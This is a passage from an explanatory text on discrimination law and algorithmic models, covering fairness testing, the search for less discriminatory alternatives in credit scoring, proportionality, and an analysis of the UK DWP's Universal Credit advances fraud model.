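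The lender must also report each group's results with their uncertainty. Suppose it approves 50 randomly chosen applicants from each group whom the model would refuse, and 30 in each group default. Both default rates are 60%, but with samples this small the true rate in either group could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, and the two rates could differ by as much as 19 points in either direction. To narrow that margin to five points, the lender would need about 740 test loans in each group, more than the number of people it refuses from either group in the example. It would have to combine several years' results or admit that it can't yet show equal precision. This is hardest for small minorities, because the lender has the fewest outcomes for them.

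When no random check can reveal the real outcome, independent measurements are the best substitute. Obermeyer and colleagues compared risk scores with laboratory results such as blood sugar, which did not depend on how much anyone had spent. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of speeding that used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how fast people drove, and found that the number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for speed.

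A good result before launch may not last, because interest rates and unemployment change, and the model itself affects who gets a loan and therefore whose repayments the lender sees. If the aim covers three years, the lender will not know until 2029 whether a loan it made in 2026 met the target. It therefore needs an early indicator, such as missed payments, and must check later that the indicator was equally reliable for both groups.

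Lenders may not have begun this work. The *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (April 2026), by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, found that eight years after the tribunal's ruling some lenders had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality and discrimination law. Some also did not keep their creditworthiness documents for the life of the loan, which makes it hard to compare what a model predicted with what the borrower did.

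## Searching for a less harmful alternative

A rule is not necessary if something else would serve its aim about as well with less harm. When the rule is a height requirement or a written exam, the argument over alternatives is often speculative, because an employer can't know how last year's candidates would have done on a different exam. But a lender can train a different model on its old records, run it on last year's applications and count how many people in each group would have got a loan. It won't know which of the people it refused would have repaid, but it can test necessity much more directly than most employers could in the older cases.

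### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

The lender's model is wrong about 450 of the 2,000 applicants. It refuses 300 who would repay and approves 150 who would default. A model that is wrong about a different 450 applicants is equally accurate, and if it wrongly refuses fewer people in group B, the gap in approvals may be smaller. Computer scientists use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of equally accurate models that make different errors. It is common because training involves many arbitrary choices. Developers can get a noticeably different model by using another random sample of the records, or just by changing the random number that starts the training process.

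*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that an American company can hardly call its model necessary if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. The paper would therefore require companies to search for such alternatives before using a model in hiring, lending or housing. Developers already train many versions and keep the most accurate, so recording the gap in approval rates between groups for each version adds little work. A refused applicant would need the lender's data and a team of engineers to carry out the same search.

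Under this proposal, a company would have to follow methods that independent research has shown to work, and make any improvement that pays for itself. It would have to spend more where the disparity is severe, and it could not use the money it had already spent on the old model as an excuse.

A search is not guaranteed to find a large improvement, because a model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows how to calculate this limit. In the lender's case, a perfect predictor would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B. Refusing 200 creditworthy people in group A would equalise the approval rates and still leave 1,800 of the 2,000 decisions correct. Equal approval rates are therefore arithmetically possible at any accuracy up to 90%, and the lender's model is only 77.5% accurate.

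Nobody could build that model, because it would require knowing in advance who will repay. But the calculation shows that different default rates alone do not make a 25-point gap unavoidable.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general. Under idealised conditions, however, a company can efficiently find a model that comes very close. A court should therefore not expect a company to find the least discriminatory model, but the difficulty of the search is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement.

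### What the lender can vary

Before training a model, the lender should write down how it will measure performance and disparity, and how much performance it would give up to reduce the disparity. It also needs to know each applicant's group. American lenders often lack this information and estimate race from surnames and addresses.

The simplest experiment is to remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. If the model predicts default just as well without the applicant's postcode, and the gap narrows, the lender doesn't need the postcode. This method misses features that matter only in combination, so the lender can search more thoroughly by testing many subsets of features. Adding features can also help. For example, a record of rent payments might identify reliable borrowers in group B who have never had a credit card.

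The lender can also change what its model predicts. Black and colleagues cite research on American tax audits in which models had a smaller disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was any fraud. The researchers didn't have to collect new data to make the change.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect the gap in approval rates between groups, even if the threshold is the same for everyone. With the three-level score described earlier, the lender refuses applicants at 60% risk. If it also refused those at 30%, it would approve 70% of group A and 20% of group B, and the gap would double to 50 percentage points.

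The lender can change the training objective as well. Training normally minimises errors, but the lender can make it minimise a sum instead:

errors + λ × approval gap

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ produces models with narrower gaps and usually more errors. A related technique, adversarial debiasing, uses a second model to detect disparities in the first and feed corrections back to it. Both techniques use group membership during training, but the finished model doesn't need it as an input.

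Finally, the lender can try other kinds of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, calls a search within one kind of model "vertical" and proposes adding a "horizontal" search across kinds. For example, a lender that had always used a simple weighted formula would also try decision trees.

### Plotting the results and checking them on fresh data

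The lender can plot each model it trains on a chart, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and the approval gap on the vertical axis. It can discard any model if another is more accurate and has a smaller gap. The remaining points form a curve, which shows how much accuracy the lender would have to give up for each further reduction in the gap.

The model that scores best in a large batch does so partly by luck, so the lender needs three separate sets of records. It trains the models on the first, picks one using the second, and measures the chosen model's performance on the third.

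Laufer and colleagues tried this on two public datasets, choosing the model with the smallest gap from batches of up to 100. On Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year, the results held up on the third set. The chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model in its batch, with no clear loss of performance. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap shrank by at most about one point, but performance improved slightly. For logistic regression, which uses a weighted formula, the gap shrank by 1.7 points, with some loss of performance. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with little initial disparity, the search produced no reliable gain.

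The chosen model was often not the one that did best on the third set. They were the same model in 30% to 73% of trials on Adult, depending on the method, and in fewer than 2% on German Credit. A company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject the model that later proves fairest, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing it for that. Black and colleagues, however, would treat a rejected model as possible evidence that the company refused a known alternative. A court could address both concerns by looking at what the company's figures showed when it chose.

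Claimants create a different problem, because they may build their alternative after seeing all the data. A claimant could offer a "model" that looks up each past borrower's outcome and approves the same share of each group among recent applicants. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap on the new ones, but it would be useless for future applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition of an alternative can work. They propose that a court ask whether one could reasonably expect the alternative to be as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. A simple alternative is more credible than a very complex one. They would judge whether the company did wrong by the data it had before launch, since it could not have known the rest.

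### When the search can stop

A company can always train one more model, and lenders have complained that nobody has told them when they may stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the search can stop when the expected benefit of another model is worth less than the cost of training it. The expected benefit is the chance that the new model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does.

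The lender knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. After t models, where t is at least two, the chance that the next one is better is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the risk of being wrong that the lender accepts. With α at 5%, the ceiling is about 11% after 61 models and 1% after 1,001. If the smallest gap so far is 18 points, no model can narrow it by more than 18, so the expected benefit of the next model is at most 2 points after 61 models and less than 0.2 after 1,001.

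These guarantees are cautious because they allow for the possibility that the next model has no gap at all. In experiments on credit, income and housing data, the true benefit of each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. But the guarantees cover only repetitions of the same training procedure. A lender that retrained one design a thousand times would have good evidence that another repetition was pointless, but no evidence about the effect of removing postcode from the model's inputs.

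### The lender's second model

Suppose the lender's search produces this alternative:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: flagged (rightly) | 250 (150) | 260 (150) |
| Group B: flagged (rightly) | 500 (300) | 440 (285) |
| Approval rates, A and B | 75% and 50% | 74% and 56% |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Creditworthy people refused | 300 | 265 |
| Defaulters approved | 150 | 165 |

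The second model narrows the approval gap from 25 points to 18 and is slightly more accurate. On a chart of accuracy against disparity it beats the first model outright. But accuracy treats every mistake as equally serious, and a lender usually loses more on a default than it does by turning away a good customer. The choice between the models depends on how much more:

| Cost of a missed default, if a wrongful refusal costs 1 | First model's total | Second model's total |
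|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 430 |
| 2 | 600 | 595 |
| 3 | 750 | 760 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 1,090 |

The second model approves 15 more defaulters and refuses 35 fewer creditworthy people, so the two models' errors cost the same in total when a missed default costs 35/15, or about 2.33, times as much as a wrongful refusal. If the lender puts the ratio at five, it can say that the second model is a less effective alternative.

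The lender's own conduct may contradict the five-to-one ratio. Suppose it uses the three-level score and approves people with a 30% risk of default. Of every 100 such people, 30 default and 70 repay. If a missed default costs five times as much as a wrongful refusal, approving them costs 150 and refusing them costs 70, so a lender that believed in that ratio would refuse them. On these costs alone, approving them makes sense only if a missed default costs less than 2.33 times (70/30) as much as a wrongful refusal, and below that ratio the second model is cheaper. The lender might have another reason to approve them, such as winning long-term customers, but it would have to show this. The argument is also risky for a claimant, because the lender could become consistent by refusing everyone at 30%, which would leave group B with an approval rate of 20%.

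The gain in accuracy may also be due to chance. The second model is correct for 20 more people than the first, but the strength of this evidence depends on how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on 200 applicants, the second is correct for 110 and the first for 90. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in six. If they disagree on only 70, the fewest these figures allow, the second is correct for 45 and the first for 25, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty. The evidence for the smaller approval gap is stronger. Even with 200 disagreements, a seven-point change is about five times the typical random variation, provided the lender measured it on fresh data.

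*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) avoids choosing a cost ratio. By default, its method accepts an alternative only if it refuses no larger a share of creditworthy applicants than the existing model and approves no larger a share of defaulters. In the paper's simple account of lending, such a model protects the lender's profits whatever the two mistakes cost. The lender's second model fails this test because it approves 27.5% of defaulters instead of 25%, although it refuses 18.9% of creditworthy applicants instead of 21.4%. The method lets the user permit a small increase, but then someone has to decide how large it can be.

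Their program searches exhaustively through linear models, which add up weighted features. Given enough time, it either finds the least discriminatory model that meets the conditions or proves that none exists. They ran 18 audits on three datasets and found an alternative each time, though for some they had to allow error rates to rise by half a point. In one audit, the existing model wrongly refused creditworthy people with short credit files more often than those with longer ones. The alternative cut that gap from 13.9 points to 3.3 and reduced both kinds of error.

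The gains held up on fresh data in 15 of the 18 audits. Testing on fresh data was essential because on German Credit, the program had 56 features and only about 200 people to search with. Several of its models refused no creditworthy applicants in that sample, which almost certainly overstates how well they would do on other applicants. A proof that no alternative exists covers only linear models with the same features and data.

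### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

The best-documented search for a less harmful alternative in real lending ended in disagreement. Upstart is an American company whose model assesses applicants for consumer loans partly on their education. In 2020, after a campaign group criticised its use of education data, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. The firm's final report is *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates. It tested different combinations of inputs and training settings, and found an alternative that would probably have reduced the disparity. Upstart updated its model before the monitor could recommend that alternative.

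The monitor and Upstart could not agree on when an alternative performs well enough. The monitor estimated a likely range for the existing model's performance and accepted any alternative whose estimated performance fell within it. Upstart compared the alternative directly with the existing model and accounted for the uncertainty in the difference between them.

These approaches can give opposite answers. With 2,000 applicants, the lender's 77.5% accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Suppose a third model is 76.5% accurate, which is well within that margin, so the monitor's approach would accept it. But if the first and third models disagree about only 70 applicants, and the first is right about 45 of them and the third about 25, a direct comparison shows that the third model is very probably worse, so Upstart's approach would reject it.

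Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, but with enough data, even a difference too small to matter to the business becomes statistically significant. The monitor's range has the opposite fault. It widens as data get scarcer, so a lender with few records would have to accept larger losses in accuracy. Neither method measures what the lost accuracy costs the business.

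The monitor's estimates of the commercial effects were mixed. An alternative could benefit Upstart directly but might harm it indirectly by affecting the lenders and investors who fund its loans. Upstart's performance measure combined the risk of default with the risk that borrowers repay early, which also affects investors' returns. The alternative was practically indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default alone.

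Relman Colfax warns that companies will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the existing model's performance exactly. Developers have usually tuned the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so most alternatives score slightly worse on it. This view is less hopeful than the one in the 2024 paper on the duty to search, but according to both, the law does not require identical performance.

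American law is unclear on how effective an alternative must be. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 defines an alternative practice by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, when the Supreme Court had not settled what an alternative had to achieve. When the Office of Legal Counsel quotes the Act, it adds the words "equally effective" in square brackets, though they are not in the text. Some lower courts have also required equal effectiveness, while the EEOC has suggested that a "comparably effective" practice is enough.

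### What lenders do in practice

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American financial institutions test their models. Every interviewee at an institution covered by the lending laws described a dedicated fair lending unit. Most said they mainly reduced disparities by dropping one feature at a time. A few described training thousands of models and choosing the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

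Many firms would accept almost no loss of performance to reduce a disparity. One interviewee said that modellers would argue over a difference of 0.000001 in a standard performance score that runs from 0 to 1. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. A court can use that comparison, because a lender that tolerates a 2% decline before retraining its model will struggle to show that the same decline for the sake of group B would damage its business.

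The fair lending unit usually only advises, and an executive can decide that an alternative isn't worth its cost. Interviewees said inspections by regulators did more than lawsuits to make firms search for alternatives. That pressure has weakened because the consumer finance regulator has finalised its proposal to remove disparate impact from its lending rules.

### When a correction becomes discrimination

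An organisation that looks for a smaller racial gap has to take race into account in some way, and this creates a legal risk of its own. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion. White candidates did better than others, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The US Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for believing that keeping the results would have made it liable.

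The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The timing of a search therefore matters. An employer that compares models before anyone applies is still designing its test. If it scores this year's candidates and then switches models because of the racial results, it is much closer to New Haven's position.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that view, it could be unlawful to choose the lender's second model because of its smaller gap. Black and colleagues argued in 2024, however, that a developer who compares the racial effects of two models makes no decision about any individual on the basis of race. They accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal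 concerns.

Their reply is persuasive as a reading of the 1991 Act, which makes an employer liable if it refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact. An employer can't identify such an alternative without comparing effects on different groups. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Constitution allows Congress to require such comparisons.

Fear of disparate treatment claims already limits how lenders search for less harmful alternatives. In the 2026 interviews, Black and colleagues found that many firms keep data on race and sex away from the people who build models. One engineer said modellers would be told to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong with it. Another firm gives its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, in case they work out applicants' race by trial and error. These precautions make it harder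 to find the alternatives that disparate impact law encourages.

In Europe, Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, argues that a hiring system breaks the law if it removes differences in outcomes between groups without regard to differences in their qualifications. The argument relies on three judgments of the European Court of Justice:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented.
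- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to assess each candidate individually and could still choose the man.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better qualified candidate of the other sex.

Poe is probably right about a system that adds points to women's scores until equal shares of men and women pass. Such a system gives women an automatic preference, without the individual assessment that made the rule in *Marschall* lawful. But the argument does not extend to every search for an alternative. Poe classes voluntarily removing neutral criteria that disadvantage a group as a softer kind of positive action, distinct from the preferences the Court rejected. An employer that drops an unhelpful criterion and scores everyone with the same new formula gives no candidate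 priority because of sex.

A man who would have been hired under the old model might object that he lost the job because of a comparison between the sexes. But if the two models are equally accurate, he had no better claim to be assessed by the old one, which may have been chosen only because of a random number. His objection is stronger if the new model is worse at identifying good workers, and weaker if the apparent difference in qualifications came from biased records, since correcting an error is not preferential treatment. EU law also requires an employer to show that its practice is necessary, which it can hardly do without comparing how the alternatives affect each group.

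The stage of the hiring process may also matter. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court allowed a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were underrepresented, because an interview is not a final result. An employer may therefore have more freedom with a model that selects people for interview than with one that decides whom to hire. All these cases concerned sex and employment, so they are a less certain guide in cases about ethnic origin or lending.

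### Doing without the model

The lender could also consider alternatives other than a new model, such as asking flagged applicants for more evidence of their income, offering them a smaller first loan, or having an officer review those close to the threshold. Black and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that in many cases a non-algorithmic alternative may reduce unlawful disparities most effectively.

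The grant-paying agency with claimants in groups C and D had a less harmful alternative. If it split its 900 investigations equally between the groups and chose people at random, it would expect to find as many frauds as before and to investigate 405 honest people in each group.

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, but returned to its existing system after comparing the two. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the project in June 2025. The model used 15 features, which did not include sex, nationality or age. In early tests it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the city reweighted the training data to reduce the difference. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more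 often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the project after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

The city would have had great difficulty justifying Smart Check under any measure of fairness, because the system found no more problem cases than caseworkers did and so offered no gain in detection to weigh against a new disparity. But the caseworkers may also be biased, so the city would need to measure their error rates for each group before concluding that they were the less harmful choice.

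## Weighing the harm against the benefit

A rule can be unlawful because it does too much harm to the people it affects, even if it serves a legitimate aim better than any gentler alternative. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice suspected that this was true of electricity meters mounted high up.

This last step of proportionality matters especially for models, because an organisation that has tuned its model carefully can often truthfully say that no alternative works quite as well. A judge who accepts this must still decide whether the model's small advantage justifies the harm.

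### What goes on each side

The organisation can count the benefit that the measure adds, but not the full importance of its aim. If fraud costs an agency £50 million a year and its model prevents £1 million of that, only the £1 million counts. If the agency could have prevented £900,000 by checking people at random, the model adds £100,000. A saving that the agency has measured in a trial deserves more weight than one it merely expects.

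The weight of the harm depends on how many people suffer it, how severe it is for each person, and whether anyone can undo it. A payment that arrives a day late usually does less damage than an eviction. A measure may also deepen a group's existing disadvantage. If group B's default rate is high partly because earlier lenders charged its members more, refusing them loans may send them back to those lenders, and their future records will look just as bad.

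No formula sets the weights, because the harm and the benefit are measured in different units. To convert both into money, a judge would have to decide how much a wrongful refusal is worth, which is most of the original question. A total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A thousand people who each lose £1 lose as much as one person who loses £1,000, but few judges would treat the two cases alike. Reasonable tribunals may therefore disagree about whether the same benefit justifies the same harm.

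### The lender's remaining choice

Suppose a court accepts that a missed default costs the lender five times as much as a wrongful refusal, despite the doubts about that ratio. The second model's mistakes then cost 1,090 units against the first model's 1,050, or 3.8% more. If the court also accepts that this difference makes the second model an inadequate substitute, the first model passes the necessity test. The court must still weigh what the lender saves by keeping the first model against the harm to applicants.

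The second model would approve 60 more people in group B and 10 fewer in group A. Of the 60, 45 would repay and 15 would default. All 10 in group A would have repaid.

If one unit is £300 of lost profit, the second model costs the lender £12,000 more. If a wrongful refusal costs a creditworthy applicant £600, as in the earlier example, the second model saves applicants £21,000, because it wrongly refuses 35 fewer people overall. The applicants' gain exceeds the lender's loss, which favours the second model. But default also hurts borrowers, through fees and a damaged credit record, and the result can depend on the size of that harm, which the lender has probably never measured. If default costs each borrower £1,000, the 15 extra defaulters lose £15,000 and the applicants' net gain falls to £6,000. That is less than the lender's £12,000 loss, so the first model comes out ahead.

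The distribution of the harm favours the second model more clearly. Creditworthy people in group B would face a 25.8% chance of refusal instead of 33.3%, while the chance for those in group A would rise from 12.5% to 13.8%. The 10 people in group A have a real complaint, but creditworthy people in their group would still be much less likely to be refused than those in group B.

The 3.8% is also a share of the cost of mistakes, not of the lender's income. If mistakes cost the lender a fifth of its income, the second model would cost it less than 1% of that income. If the disadvantage is linked to ethnic origin, a European or British court would probably find the first model disproportionate, unless the lender showed that its margins were too thin to cover the cost.

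### The Universal Credit advances model

In July 2025 Britain's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), published a justification of this kind for a model already in use. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants wait five weeks for payment (Institute for Government, 2026) and can ask for an advance to cover the wait. They repay the advance without interest from later benefit payments over up to 24 months, according to a minister's answer to *House of Commons written question 27326* (UK Parliament, 2026).

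Advances attracted fraud soon after the department began taking applications online. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, cites an official estimate of 100,000 fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) describes the department's response. Since May 2022, a machine learning model trained on past claims has scored requests for advances by their risk of fraud. If a score exceeds a threshold, the department pauses the payment and a caseworker reviews the request. Caseworkers also receive some randomly chosen requests. They don't see the score or know when the model made the referral. The results of their reviews become training data for the model.

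### How the department measured disparity

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, the department calculated the share of requests that the model referred and the share of those referrals that a caseworker then rejected. The second share is the model's precision if every rejected request was fraudulent. The department then divided each share by a comparison group's and called a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 "notable", using thresholds adapted from the four-fifths rule.

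| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of rejection rates after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
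| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The extraordinary figure for people over 65 comes from only 0.1% of the data, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit.

The department considers a result "good" if the two ratios move in the same direction. By that standard, the model did well for younger claimants, couples and people who reported an illness, but badly for non-UK nationals and everyone over 44. The department acknowledged that the model was working less well than it expected for some groups, and promised to retrain it.

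This standard is a poor guide, because a high rejection rate among referred requests does not mean that fraud is common in the group. A model that was equally reliable for two groups with different fraud rates would refer one group more often, but the rejection rates after referral would be about the same. The figures for non-UK nationals fit that pattern, yet the department treated them as a problem. It assessed the figures for couples as good, although they do not fit the pattern. Even if every referral of a single claimant were correct, at least 76% of the referrals of couples would be wrong.

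Equal precision does not settle whether the difference in treatment is justified for non-UK nationals either. As with the lender's group B, honest people in a group that the model refers more often also face more wrongful referrals. A request from a non-UK national is more than twice as likely as one from a UK national to lead to a wrongful referral.

The department published only ratios, so nobody outside it can calculate how many referrals are wrong in each group, but we can work out some limits. Even if every referral of people aged 25 to 34 were right, at most 82% of referrals of people aged 35 to 44 would be. For people aged 55 to 65, the limit is about 48%, so most of their referrals are wrong.

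### The characteristics it could not test

The department said it could measure only one of the nine protected characteristics, age. Claimants can answer an equality questionnaire, but too few of those the model referred had done so. The department requires answers from at least 70% of a group, because the people who respond may differ from those who don't. It therefore has no results for sex, disability or religion, or for combined groups such as older women.

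The 70% rule is a sensible precaution against misleading statistics, but the department could still collect better ones by surveying a random sample of the people it refers, or by estimating ethnic origin from names and addresses, as American lenders do. Even an uncertain estimate would show whether there was a large disparity to investigate.

Race is a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, and section 9 defines it to include nationality. It is therefore misleading for the department to write that the Act mentions nationality but does not make it a protected characteristic. The ratio of 2.27 is evidence of a disparity that the department may have to justify.

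### Checking the aim, suitability and alternatives

The aim is the easiest part of the justification to establish. The department wants to protect public money from people who take advances they are not entitled to, and a court is unlikely to call that illegitimate.

The department's main evidence of suitability is that the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than random selection. Its assessment describes the comparison sample as a mixture of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, a figure of 2.9 would be impossible, because the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, and the model could look at most twice as good. The department may mean that it sampled the same fraction of each kind, so that the mixture resembled requests as a whole, but it does not say so.

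On that more favourable reading, the model is suitable overall but not for every group. A referred single claimant is about 2.9 times as likely to be committing fraud as someone picked at random, but a referred couple is about 0.7 times as likely. Caseworkers would find more fraud by checking random requests instead of those couples.

In all these figures, a caseworker's rejection counts as proof of fraud. An honest claimant who can't find the right document might be counted as a fraudster, and that mistake would enter the training data. The random referrals reduce this risk, since caseworkers also check some requests that the model rated low-risk.

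The justification is weakest on alternatives. In the assessment, the department compares the model with the extremes of doing nothing and demanding evidence from everybody before it pays. Its transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), has a field for alternatives considered, where the department states that its other fraud controls complement the model and do not replace it. Before the model, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment, which probably burdened honest people as a whole more.

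Neither document mentions a different threshold, a different set of inputs or a rival model. The National Audit Office says the model uses age because age can affect the value of an advance, so the department could, for example, test a version that uses the value itself instead. Using age isn't automatically unlawful, because in Britain an organisation can justify even direct discrimination if it is because of age, but the department would have to show that the model needs age as an input.

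The plan to retrain the model also suggests that a less harmful version may be possible. The prison chaplain's case suggests that this need not make the existing version unlawful in the meantime. But the assessment contains no deadline for the retraining and no target for reducing the disparities.

### The benefit and the harm

The department concludes that it is "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model, with "minimal concerns" about discrimination. It bases this conclusion on the safeguards, the statistical results, the short delays and the model's performance.

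The assessment describes the benefit mainly in terms of the size of the problem. The department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million. It says the model "contributed to more than halving" the problem, but not how much the model saved.

The National Audit Office later reported savings of £4.4 million over three years, or about £1.5 million a year. In a letter to Parliament's spending committee, the department's most senior official put the direct saving at under £5 million, from around 7,000 rejected requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Other controls had prevented much more. The department has no estimate of what the model costs, because it can't separate that from its other spending on data analysis. The net benefit is therefore unknown, and could be negative.

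Schofield also wrote that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. But caseworkers already check random requests to test the model, and their results should allow at least a rough estimate. This would narrow the current range, which starts at zero.

The harm to each honest claimant is usually modest compared with losing a loan or a job, and the department can often put it right. When the model referred a request and a caseworker approved it, the median wait was one day, while requests that no fraud control had flagged went through the same day. A rejected claimant can apply again, and the rejection doesn't automatically end the main benefit claim.

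However, the median doesn't measure the longest waits, and the department gives no other figure. The department calculated the median only for people whose requests it approved, which excludes anyone whom a caseworker wrongly rejected. People ask for an advance because they need money before their first payment, and even a short delay can be serious for someone who can't buy food. Human review, which the department calls its ultimate safeguard, may prevent wrongful rejections, but it can't prevent the delay or the demand for more evidence, because both begin when the model refers the request.

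The assessment also omits the number of honest claimants referred, which is needed to weigh the harm against the benefit. The model leads to about 2,300 rejections a year. If half its referrals are correct, it also sends about 2,300 honest claimants a year for review and saves roughly £630 for each of them. If only one in five is correct, it sends about 9,300 and saves roughly £160 for each. Both savings figures are before caseworkers' wages. A court might accept a day's delay for each honest claimant if it saved £630 but hesitate if it saved £160, particularly if the burden fell mostly on older people and foreigners.

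Unlike Amsterdam's abandoned pilot, this model appears to find more fraud than the method it was compared with, and its benefit might well outweigh its harm. But the department would have to prove its justification in court, and the published assessment would probably not be enough. It gives neither the model's savings nor the number of people wrongly referred, and it discusses no serious alternative. The department may have better evidence in its files. It published the assessment three years after it began using the model, so a court might also want to know what the department had considered at the start.

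### The critics and the department's replies

*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, describes the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". It says internal documents show consistent, statistically significant disparities, and calls on the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. That demand goes further than the law, which lets an organisation try to justify a disparity that nobody can explain. But a department that doesn't know why its model refers so many older people will struggle to show that those referrals are unavoidable.

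Caroline Selman, a researcher at the legal charity Public Law Project, told Trendall that the small savings raise "questions about the proportionality of that tool". This is the strongest criticism, because Selman accepts the department's own figures. A spokesperson replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call". Neither point answers her criticism, since a model can be three times better than chance and still save very little. Trendall also quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

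Members of Parliament questioned officials at a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). Neil Couling, the official in charge of fraud, said the model over-refers older people because pensioners can't normally claim Universal Credit, although they can if their partner is younger. When an MP pointed out that the problem starts at age 45, Couling replied that pensioners can have much younger partners. The explanation is plausible for people over 65, but it seems unlikely that enough people aged 45 to 54 live with pensioners to account for the figures. If Couling is right, the department could probably solve much of the problem by training the model to recognise these couples.

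Couling also said he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment" because fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics. For example, someone might falsely claim to be disabled to get more money, and a model that catches such people will seem to target disabled claimants. This is a good reason not to judge the model by referral rates alone. But the example doesn't fit this model, which was much less likely to refer people who reported an illness than others. Honest claimants also bear the same burden whether or not fraudsters have imitated them.

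### Nationality and the evidence outsiders could not see

At the same hearing, Couling explained the referrals of non-UK nationals to the Public Accounts Committee by saying that people from abroad are not allowed to claim Universal Credit, but some who live in Britain can. He said the model "picks up those sorts of things" and the department would have to retrain it.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens and some other Europeans living in Britain since Brexit, looked into the same concern. Its decision, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026), reports that the department showed the IMA classified information during meetings and a site visit, which assured it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA concluded that the Europeans whose rights it protects were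 at no increased risk of disadvantage from the model, and took no further action.

Couling and the IMA could both be right. The model may use proxies for nationality, such as a short history in British records. If so, leaving nationality out of the inputs rules out only the most obvious form of direct discrimination, and does not explain why the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. The IMA's conclusion about risk would need separate evidence, perhaps figures showing that the Europeans it protects fare better than other foreigners. It published no such figures, so its assurance is hard to evaluate.

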